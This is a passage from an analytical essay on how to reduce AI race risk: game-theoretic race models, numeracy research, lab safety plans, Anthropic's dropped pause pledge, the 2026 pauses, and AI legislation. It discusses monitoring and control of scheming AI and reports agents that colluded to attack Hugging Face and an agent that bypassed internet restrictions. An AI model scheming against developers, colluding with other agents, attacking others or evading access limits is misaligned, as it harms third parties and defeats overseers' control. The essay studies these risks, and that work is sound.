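| Their own only | 50% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 30% |

Every team in the model reasons perfectly, yet the chance of disaster can exceed one half. Knowing more about capabilities also increases the risk. A team that knows nothing about them has to choose its level of safety without knowing whether it is ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how cautious it can be before the second team can compete. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it sets safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

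This result is about knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't show that ignorance is safer than good reasoning. The teams in the model already know exactly how risky it is to skimp on precautions, so the model doesn't show what happens when people who have underestimated a danger learn the truth. The result about capabilities doesn't always hold, either. In a related model of races between states, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if the gap between them is wide, but gives them more reason to cut corners if they are close.

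Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. When firms can react, being able to see each other's progress makes cheating less worthwhile. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have good reason to be open with each other, though news that a rival is close behind could still tempt the leader to hurry.

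### Better reasoning for any purpose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity describes what a team wants, and reasoning skill serves whatever aims a person has. A team with enmity *e* would get a payoff of 1 − *e* if it let its rival succeed safely, and would expect 1 − *d* if it won with a chance *d* of disaster. It therefore prefers to win whenever *d* is less than *e*. By its own standards, a team with an enmity of 0.8 would be right to accept a 79 percent chance of disaster to keep its rival from succeeding.

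*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of an extreme case: officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they think falling behind a rival is unacceptable. Training might help such officials estimate the risk better, but it would not settle how bad it is to fall behind. Company directors could reason just as clearly and still race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms will race for artificial general intelligence even when achieving it has negative expected value.

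Aims sometimes depend on beliefs. Someone may dread a rival's success because they wrongly think the rival would use it to attack them, and better evidence could reduce that enmity. In the model, halving enmity lowers the risk at every level of information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreement on common aims, most of which a course in reasoning does not provide.

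Skilled reasoners might also use their skill to defend their own side. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this by asking Americans to interpret the results of an invented study. Some saw data on a skin cream, and others saw similar data on gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a problem. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people notice that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But the share of cities where crime rose was

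223 ÷ (223 + 75) ≈ 75 percent with gun control, and 107 ÷ (107 + 21) ≈ 84 percent without it.

Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers did better on a problem about whether a skin cream worked. On a problem about whether gun control reduced crime, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. If this were generally true, training people to reason could make public disputes worse.

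The finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. They also ran their own test with 2,355 Americans on five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Kahan's side had blamed earlier failures on small and unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and his colleagues confirmed with one of the original researchers that their sample was representative enough. More numerate people were more accurate, and by practically the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control itself, politics made a difference of 19 percentage points among the less numerate half and 2 among the more numerate half. The gap between the halves could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite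 direction to the original result.

Across all five subjects, people were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political side, and being good with numbers didn't reduce this gap. The evidence suggests that better reasoners are more accurate on divisive questions but no less partisan. It comes from people who already differed in numeracy, so it can't establish what effect training would have.

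### When a few people decide

The premise is easier to defend when the group is small. *Jury Theorems* notes that some deciding bodies have only a few members or just one. If the head of a company can stop a launch alone, training that improves her judgement directly improves the company's decision, regardless of how votes combine or whether the public is divided. But her aims also count for more, and she may have nobody to correct her. She also has rivals, so she is still playing one of the two games.

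In the assurance game, accurate beliefs help even if the two sides want different things. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about their own profits and would gladly take each other's customers, but they can still restrain themselves because the disaster would ruin both. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to others. Two sides that agree on how likely the disaster is can discuss slowing down without settling anything else first, but if their estimates differ, they may not agree that there is a problem.

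This is a reason to train decision-makers from rival companies or governments together. Each side might learn how the technology could fail in a separate course, but it would have to guess whether the other had learned it too. A joint exercise would let each side watch the other work through the evidence and accept the conclusion, though it would still have to judge whether the other meant to act on it.

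## Technical work and influence inside companies

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and their staff decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Someone who wants those decisions to go well can influence them directly by inventing safer methods for the companies to use, or by taking a job at one and arguing for caution. Several of CFAR's most influential alumni have done one or the other. Like rationality training, each approach works only if several steps all succeed.

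### From a safety method to a safer system

For technical research, the chain runs like this:

1. Researchers find a method that makes AI systems safer or reveals which ones are dangerous.
2. The method works on the most capable systems.
3. The companies building those systems adopt it.
4. They keep using it, and act on what they learn from it, even when this costs them time or money.
5. Enough companies do all this before the decision deadline.

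Companies readily adopt a safety method that also improves their products. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train a system by asking people which of two attempts they prefer, which helps when nobody can write down the goal exactly. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language models. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and its rivals soon used the method too.

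The chain is weakest at step 4, where safety takes resources and gives the company nothing to sell. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, addressed this problem in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027, will follow whatever plan he gives it, and won't accept a delay of more than three months. He also assumed no scientific breakthroughs in safety, no major new laws or treaties, and nobody willing to stop racing.

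On those assumptions, Hobbhahn thinks at least two things have to go right. The company must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. And the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be "scheming", meaning secretly working against its developers in ways they can't catch or stop. The company could then have that AI do something like a century of safety research in under a year, and use the results to make the AI's successor safe. Hobbhahn lists but does not defend the assumption that the company's leaders would use the AI for safety. They could also use it to build the next model faster.

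Most of Hobbhahn's plan is about catching a scheming AI. Current systems write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. If this text reflects the real reasons for what a system does, the company can have other programs read it and raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the company needs "control", which means assuming the AI is scheming and limiting the damage it could do. Hobbhahn would use each approach as a backup for the other. Two checks that each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions will together miss only 4 percent if their failures are independent, but up to 20 percent if the same tricks get past both. He admits a better plan would include evidence that its defences fail in different circumstances.

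He also suggests that companies accept twice the running cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times for high-stakes ones, to keep a system's reasoning readable. But he concedes that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay this either. A low cost doesn't guarantee that companies will adopt a measure. In January 2025 he thought nobody had tried very hard to make monitoring work, even though the simplest monitors cost almost nothing to run.

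Acting on bad news can cost much more. Under a 2025 plan from Anthropic, staff would audit a model several times during training for signs of misalignment, meaning aims its developers did not intend. If they found any, they would rewind part of the training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why the problem looked intractable. This is sensible, but the company would have to accept that the problem looked intractable in a product it had already spent a great deal of money on.

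*We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the EA Forum, criticises company plans for needing too many things to go right. Its example is Google's plan of April 2025, which it considers the best of them. That plan fails if any one of eight conditions fails. Like the job-training programmes Weiss described, such a plan can easily fail even if each condition is likely to hold. Alternatives help a great deal. If part of a plan needs only one of two independent conditions, and each has a 70 percent chance of holding, that part works 91 percent of the time.

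### From a job to a changed decision

The chain for influence from within has different steps:

1. A company hires someone who cares about safety.
2. She still cares once she has colleagues, a salary and perhaps shares there.
3. She hears about an important decision while it is still open.
4. She convinces the people who make it.
5. The company accepts the cost, and its rivals don't cancel out the benefit.

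The last step is the weakest, because an employee who persuades her own managers hasn't persuaded the managers at other companies. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, her managers may agree with her about the danger and still refuse to slow down.

Scientists tried to restrain their own technology twice in the twentieth century, with opposite results. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. One technical precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for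 much of the American research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded in 1976 and relaxed them later as the danger came to look smaller.

The other attempt came in June 1945, when seven scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, and predicted an arms race if the government refused. Within days, a panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through official channels and probably never reached Truman.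 The United States bombed Hiroshima 20 days after the date on the petition.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | The atomic bomb, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The scientists ran the experiments and could stop them | The army had the bomb and controlled the scientists' route to the president |
| Unity | Leaders of the field asked for the pause, and most of the meeting backed the rules | The government's own scientific advisers disagreed with Franck and Szilard |
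| Incentives | A pause cost some months of research, and scientists feared stricter rules from outside | Officials wanted to end a war and had spent about $2 billion on the project |

Even the scientists in Chicago disagreed. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance to surrender before full use of the bomb, 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States, and 15 percent wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective.

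Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. AI researchers have something like the biologists' access, since a company can't easily train a model if the people who run the training refuse. But their incentives are much worse, since Berg and his colleagues paused before there was much of a biotechnology industry, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

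### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In a talk for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he and his co-founders left OpenAI partly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously. Anthropic is a good test of the insider approach because people who worry about AI founded the company and still run it.

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the precautions each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't have the precautions ready before a model reached the next level. It removed this promise on February 24, 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Slashdot's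 *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising a TIME report, adds that the company will match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had defended policies of this kind as first drafts that companies should try out and keep revising, because proper research on AI risk could take decades. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise the policies and whether they resolve the open questions. By that standard, releasing a new version is not wrong in itself. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop because stopping had become a serious disadvantage, and such a promise matters only in that situation.

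Anthropic was fairly open about this. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, the company also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, but the reasons Kaplan gave were about competitors.

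Insiders made this decision, and competition seems to have been their main reason. The first four steps of the chain held about as well as anyone could hope, since the people deciding cared about safety, and Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. A course in reasoning might not have changed their minds. If they were right about the race, they had reasoned correctly. They may also have found the argument persuasive because it let them carry on, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether they did.

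### The letter and the pauses

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Earlier that month, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were taking part in a security test in which each was supposed to work alone. They found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

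The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needed them. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the letter as a call to slow down, which is more than they asked for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points this out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and still strongly endorses the request.

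The letter is only partly comparable to Szilard's petition. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web report that the signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the employees were not defying their leaders. They also addressed the letter to the government rather than to their employers. That makes sense if Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is right that no single company can risk slowing down alone. But the letter therefore provides no evidence on whether staff can influence a reluctant employer.

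The companies took stronger action after the incidents. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed that pause to an agent that had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training.

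Both companies already employed people who worried about such problems but kept training until something went wrong, so the incidents look like the main cause of these pauses. Safety staff probably still mattered, because somebody had to investigate what the agents had done and work out what to fix. The companies also stopped without waiting for each other. OpenAI paused for its own reasons and at its own expense, without knowing whether its rivals would follow, which is more restraint than the simple race game predicts.

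### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. La Tercera reports that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too limited for researchers to study problems such as deception properly. He said he changed his mind because AI was starting to help build better AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. He thought an agreement between companies would need an exemption from American competition law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, which allows other people to watch the company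 but doesn't slow it down.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Amodei's essay didn't mention him, though Infobae found the two men's diagnoses almost identical. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Coxon's departure made safety a mainstream concern, which would have helped the essay's reception. The essay quickly led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise to admit evaluators as well. Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Romero compared Amodei's position to Oppenheimer's when he faced Truman.

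METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and reported in November that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of the conclusions. He said Anthropic had redacted much of the report because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

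Amodei's second essay, on November 30, announced a greater sacrifice. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted all companies to wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

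He said that no incident had prompted the delay. METR's report can't have prompted it either, because the company had already mentioned such a delay in the prospectus it filed on October 26 (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*). The remaining explanations are the company's own leaders or the wider pressure that *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as mounting over those months. This is the best case in the 2026 record for influence from within, but the decision came soon after the summer's incidents, and the people in charge were once again the ones responsible for it.

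Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. It does believe that the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. A company working twice as fast as before would have to stop for six weeks in every twelve to return to its old pace.

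For technical researchers, the most useful detail is that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other staff to follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number alone doesn't show how serious the issues were, but most of the fixes probably needed people's time more than new discoveries. This suggests that the company had lacked willingness to do safety work as well as methods for doing it.

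OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to an essay that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. An insider seems to have shaped OpenAI's position, but he was one of its most senior scientists, and the company has not yet had to give anything up for it.

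### Does safety work help the race along?

Many people who worry about AI think safety researchers should stay out of these companies. They argue that the researchers' presence reassures customers, officials and new recruits, and that their work speeds the company up by solving problems that would have delayed a product. Critics call safety work "safety washing" when it improves a company's image without changing any decision that matters to the company. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI companies as one of its four main ways to reduce risk, though it acknowledges that its audience often assumes such companies do more harm than good.

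The usual reply is that AI development won't stop just because cautious people refuse to take part, and that less cautious people will then make the decisions. Amodei adds that a careful company can improve its rivals by example, an idea he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, is a public example of the same effect.

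Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He argues that spreading its safety practices does little to make up for this if they aren't good enough. He also says the companies haven't given the evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. The release dates give the critics some support too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more frontier models ten days before its shares began trading. But Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

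A made-up example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a careless company will otherwise build AGI first, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. A careful company then enters the race. It has an even chance of winning, and would run a 20 percent risk if it did. The overall risk falls to

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 percent.

But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds more than 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the world would have been safer without the careful company. The preference training behind ChatGPT had roots in safety research and helped start a commercial boom, which suggests that the added hurry can be large. Nobody has a good estimate of how much hurry is added, or of how much safer the careful companies are.

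One additional employee changes much less on either side, so her choice of job matters more than the general argument. Someone who builds monitors for agents that a company already uses adds little to its speed, while someone who makes a model more obedient may improve the product as much as its safety. Her influence also depends on how much the company needs her. Franck and Szilard objected when the bomb was nearly finished and the army could use it without them. AI researchers are still hard to replace, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. If that changes, companies will find it easier to ignore their researchers' objections.

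## Government action and public pressure

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its competitors weren't bound by one. A law that applies to every developer would remove that reason. In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, each company's payoff is exactly 1 higher if it races than if it holds back, whatever the other does, so a fine of 2 for racing would make holding back the better choice for both. Neither company would have to reason any better or want anything different. But a government has to be able to tell which companies are racing, and it can fine only those in its jurisdiction.

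People who want such rules can advise officials, build public demand or work for an international agreement.

### From advice or protest to a rule

Advising officials is the most direct route. A few dozen people can carry out the whole process, but one powerful opponent can stop them. An adviser needs a proposal that would reduce the danger and a hearing with an official who has the power to act on it. That official has to win over colleagues, the proposal has to get past lobbyists and a possible veto with its important parts intact, and an agency has to enforce the result.

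In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. But the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Courses can make officials more willing to use evidence, as in the Pakistani trial, but training Utah's senators would not have removed the White House's objection.

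Building public demand involves far more people. They have to hear about the danger, believe it is real, and care enough to change how they vote or spend their time. Politicians have to notice, and the public has to settle on a measure that would help. That measure then faces the same lobbyists and vetoes as an adviser's proposal.

Only an international agreement can restrain a rival country. Each government has to conclude that joint restraint serves it better than racing, negotiators have to find terms that each side can check, and each country then has to write those terms into its own law. As in the assurance game, shared fear of the technology isn't enough unless each side trusts the other to hold back, so they need good ways to check.

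### Policy windows

Legislatures can ignore a proposal for years and then pass it within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He built on a 1972 theory that problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently inside an organisation and combine unpredictably (described in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something that needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and officials' willingness to act. Major change becomes possible when all three meet. This opportunity is called a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting.

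Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a remedy from scratch, so somebody has to prepare one in advance. This differs from the usual picture, in which officials notice a problem, compare the remedies and choose the best. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most opportunities to change policy pass unused.

On October 29, 2026, a scandal broke over ties between the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties in Congress then tried to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. They could take much of the language from four existing bills. The Commerce Department acted sooner, issuing a rule on November 16 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data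 centres abroad. Because the scandal was about espionage, it helped people who wanted to keep chips from China more than it helped people worried about AI itself.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because anyone looking back at a law can find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply the idea superficially. But people can follow the advice to prepare without predicting when a window will open. Writing a bill early takes little effort compared with the opportunity lost if they have nothing to offer when one does.

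### A halt, gradual rules or no rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed raising the sanity waterline in 2009, now calls for a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can choose or check what goals a system will end up with. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. Because this would happen no matter who built it, they believe a halt in one country would not be enough.

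They want international monitoring of advanced AI chips, and suggest that it cover any collection of more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because such methods could eventually let developers do the same work with fewer chips. After two decades of technical research, MIRI said in a January 2024 strategy statement that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put policy and public communication first. In a May 2024 statement, it set the goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

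The case for a complete halt depends heavily on the claim that there will be no second chance. If early failures are visible and survivable, governments can tighten their rules as they learn, and a halt would give up large benefits for little in return. A halt would also require inspections inside the data centres of rival military powers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think the alternative is extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 5 percent could reasonably prefer milder rules that are more likely to pass.

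The main gradual proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would apply to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these developers would have to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much closer to a halt. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency was in place.

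Supporters of gradual rules can argue that such rules inform officials and create an agency able to enforce something stricter later. But weak federal rules can displace stronger ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years, and reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate at which Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". By then, Trahan had already moved towards the critics with her November 19 outline, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

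The American administration opposes binding rules, mainly because of the race with China. President Trump has insisted that regulation would inhibit American innovation and help China take the lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump has also repeatedly called warnings of danger a "hoax" (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

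The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, which the group's economist assumed would follow. The complaint about conflicting state laws is better supported, since states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 alone.

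The argument about China deserves the most weight, because a rule that slowed only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to catch up. But that risk is also a reason to seek an agreement with China, and by November Trump was saying he had agreed to one.

### How long a law takes

Three laws already impose duties on the developers of the most capable models. In the table, "passed" means signed or given final approval, "enforceable" means an authority can impose fines, and intervals are measured from month to month.

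| Law | Proposed | Passed | Enforceable | Proposal to passage | Passage to enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 37 months | 27 months | 64 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 13 months | 22 months |

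The European figure is a little unfair because the Commission's April 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. Member states did not agree on a version that covered those models until December 2022, and counting from then gives 44 months. The duties also began a year before the fines did.

California's figure understates how long its law took. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Counting from that first bill, California took 23 months to get an enforceable law. SB 53 passed quickly partly because it requires less than SB 1047, and partly because legislators had already spent a year arguing about the earlier bill.

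All three laws mainly require developers to explain how they manage serious risks and to report what goes wrong. The European law also requires them to assess and reduce those risks. None limits how capable a system may be or how fast companies may develop it, so the laws would not have changed the race that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. A law strict enough to change that race would probably meet more opposition and take longer to pass.

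The FRONTIER Act would be enforceable in July 2027 if it took as long as SB 53, in May 2028 at New York's pace, and in November 2031 at Europe's. The president has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so Congress might also have to override a veto. The Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

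### The White House accord and the talks with China

Governments can move faster by asking for promises than by passing laws. On September 29, 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump and the heads or other senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to an independent external audit and oversight by their boards.

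The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and Trump calls it industry self-regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Desai (2026) sees a large loophole in the audit clause and asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a stricter clause, but her question is fair when each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

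CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date. The first deadline is 93 days after the signing, a shorter time than any of the three laws took to go from passage to enforcement.

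A promise with no penalty for breaking it does not change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. It could help more in an assurance game, but only if the auditors let each company see whether the others kept their promises.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had reached their own agreement a few days earlier. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they planned a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet in November. Through the channel, each government could explain to the other that an attack by runaway agents was not deliberate. The investor Stephen Wu points out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

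The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", but he gave no details or dates. This was a considerable change, since he had called the warnings a hoax two months earlier. His government had tightened the chip rules four days before the announcement, and it added more companies to its export restriction list three days after.

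Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. No agreement reached by early December limits how fast either country develops AI. A working channel would still be useful if it gave officials practice exchanging the information that a later agreement would need.

### What voters want and what protests change

In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed. Gallup combined two kinds of rule in this question and didn't ask what people would give up for them, so the result shows broad agreement but gives little indication of its strength.

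By the 2026 midterm elections, AI had begun to affect votes. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, but the question didn't separate fear of losing control of AI from anger about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. These may slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build elsewhere, and a quiet data centre whose operator pays for its electricity can still be used to train a dangerous model.

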